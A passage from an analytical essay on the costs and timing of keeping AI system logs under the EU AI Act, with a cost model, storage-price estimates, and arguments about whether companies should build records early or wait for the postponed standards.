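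| Holding the records costs twice as much (*k* = 0.4) | 0.6 |
| Nine-tenths of the work fits the rule (*m* = 0.9) | 0, since the retrofit saving is already enough |

If the EU adds 16 months to the two-year wait, the early builder's holding costs rise and *L* has to exceed about 0.47. But the company also has 16 more months in which something could go wrong. Averaged over the wait, the loss it must expect to avoid rises from 0.10 to 0.14 a year. That figure approaches *k* as the wait gets longer, because the saving on the eventual retrofit is spread over more years. If a company expects to wait a very long time, each year's records have to be worth roughly what they cost to hold.

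For a company whose product clearly falls under Annex III, *p* is much higher than 0.6, because the law already exists. If *p* is 0.95 and the other numbers stay the same, the expected saving is 1.9, and building early is worthwhile even if nothing goes wrong. Such a company is mainly uncertain about how much of its early work will fit the rules.

The formula assumes that logs are perfect evidence and does not discount future spending. It also counts only the losses that records prevent, so a company whose logs might help its opponents in court should subtract that expected harm from *L*. The formula works best for one kind of record at a time, because *k* and *m* are very different for a hash of the weights and a full transcript.

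### Storing a million exchanges a day

Disk space is usually a small part of *k*. The estimates below assume a million exchanges a day, deletion after 183 days and an illustrative storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month. They leave out compression and extra copies.

| What the company stores | Size per exchange | New data per day | Total held | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times, version identifier and hashes | 0.5 kB | 0.5 GB | 92 GB | About $2 |
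| The same, with the full text of a short chat | 5 kB | 5 GB | 915 GB | About $18 |
| An agent's run, with long tool outputs | 200 kB | 200 GB | 36.6 TB | About $730 |

Keeping three copies would triple these prices, and a searchable index would add more. The total would still be modest for a service with a million exchanges a day.

The expected cost of a breach can exceed the cost of storage. If the company thinks its stored chats have a 1-in-500 chance of leaking each year, and that a leak would cost $5 million, the risk adds $10,000 a year to *k*, compared with about $220 for storage. Both the probability and the damage are guesses, but a company that budgets only for storage has left out most of the cost. The company also has to pay staff to restrict access, answer deletion requests and retrieve records.

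### The case for waiting

The AI Act's postponement is an argument for waiting. A company that did nothing before August 2026 avoided the cost of logging for at least another 16 months, and it can now read an amendment that competitors that built early had to guess at. Guessing what form the records must take is especially risky. For example, a broker that built an audit trail in 1998 would have waited until 2022 for the SEC to accept it under Rule 17a-4.

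Waiting also lets a company build to the final logging standards and expect nearly all its work to fit. It may avoid part of the retrofit cost, because it can start when the standards appear rather than when the duty begins. Tools may also improve in the meantime. Menzies and colleagues found no large penalty for delay, and suggest that one possible reason is that modern programming tools make it easier to reorganise large systems. If that is right, *r* may fall while the company waits.

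This argument depends on the timetable. The five and a half months between the standard's listed publication date and December 2027 may be enough for a company with one product and a few engineers, but Meta needed years just to catalogue and label its data. The standard could also be late again, and the EU may not grant a second postponement.

Small companies have a further reason to wait. Designing a log takes about as much effort for a hundred customers as for a hundred thousand, so a small company spends more per customer. Demirer and colleagues found that the GDPR raised data costs less for larger firms. The Act allows smaller companies simpler documentation and quality-management systems scaled to their size, and the amendment extends this relief to slightly larger ones, but none of them is exempt from Article 12. A start-up that spends its first year on compliance may run out of money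 before the rule applies. If its product is low-risk and has few users, *L* is probably small too. A small company whose software screens job applicants is different because a single wrongful rejection can do as much harm as one by a large company's software.

The most far-reaching objection is that voluntary practice can become law. If the largest developers log everything, regulators may come to regard that as the normal standard of care, and smaller competitors would then have to match it. This worry has some basis in the Act. Article 25 ties what suppliers must provide to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which depends on what companies already do. Codes of practice for general-purpose models are voluntary and, according to the amendment, have limited legal effect. But providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate to show that they comply, which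 gives them a strong reason to treat it as a rule.

Large companies might welcome such a rule if it burdened their rivals more. The rule could also entrench a bad practice, such as keeping the full text of every conversation when a version identifier and a few warnings would be enough. A company that volunteers to collect too much may therefore burden people who never use its product.

But waiting may not produce a better rule. The EU postponed its duties partly because the standards were unfinished, and standards committees without experience of working systems are likely to ask for the wrong fields. Companies that try small logs, and publish what the logs cost and which entries investigators used, would give those committees a reason to require less. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, lists further guidance the Commission has yet to publish, including on monitoring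 systems after release. That guidance is due by September 2027, so evidence from companies already keeping logs could still influence it.
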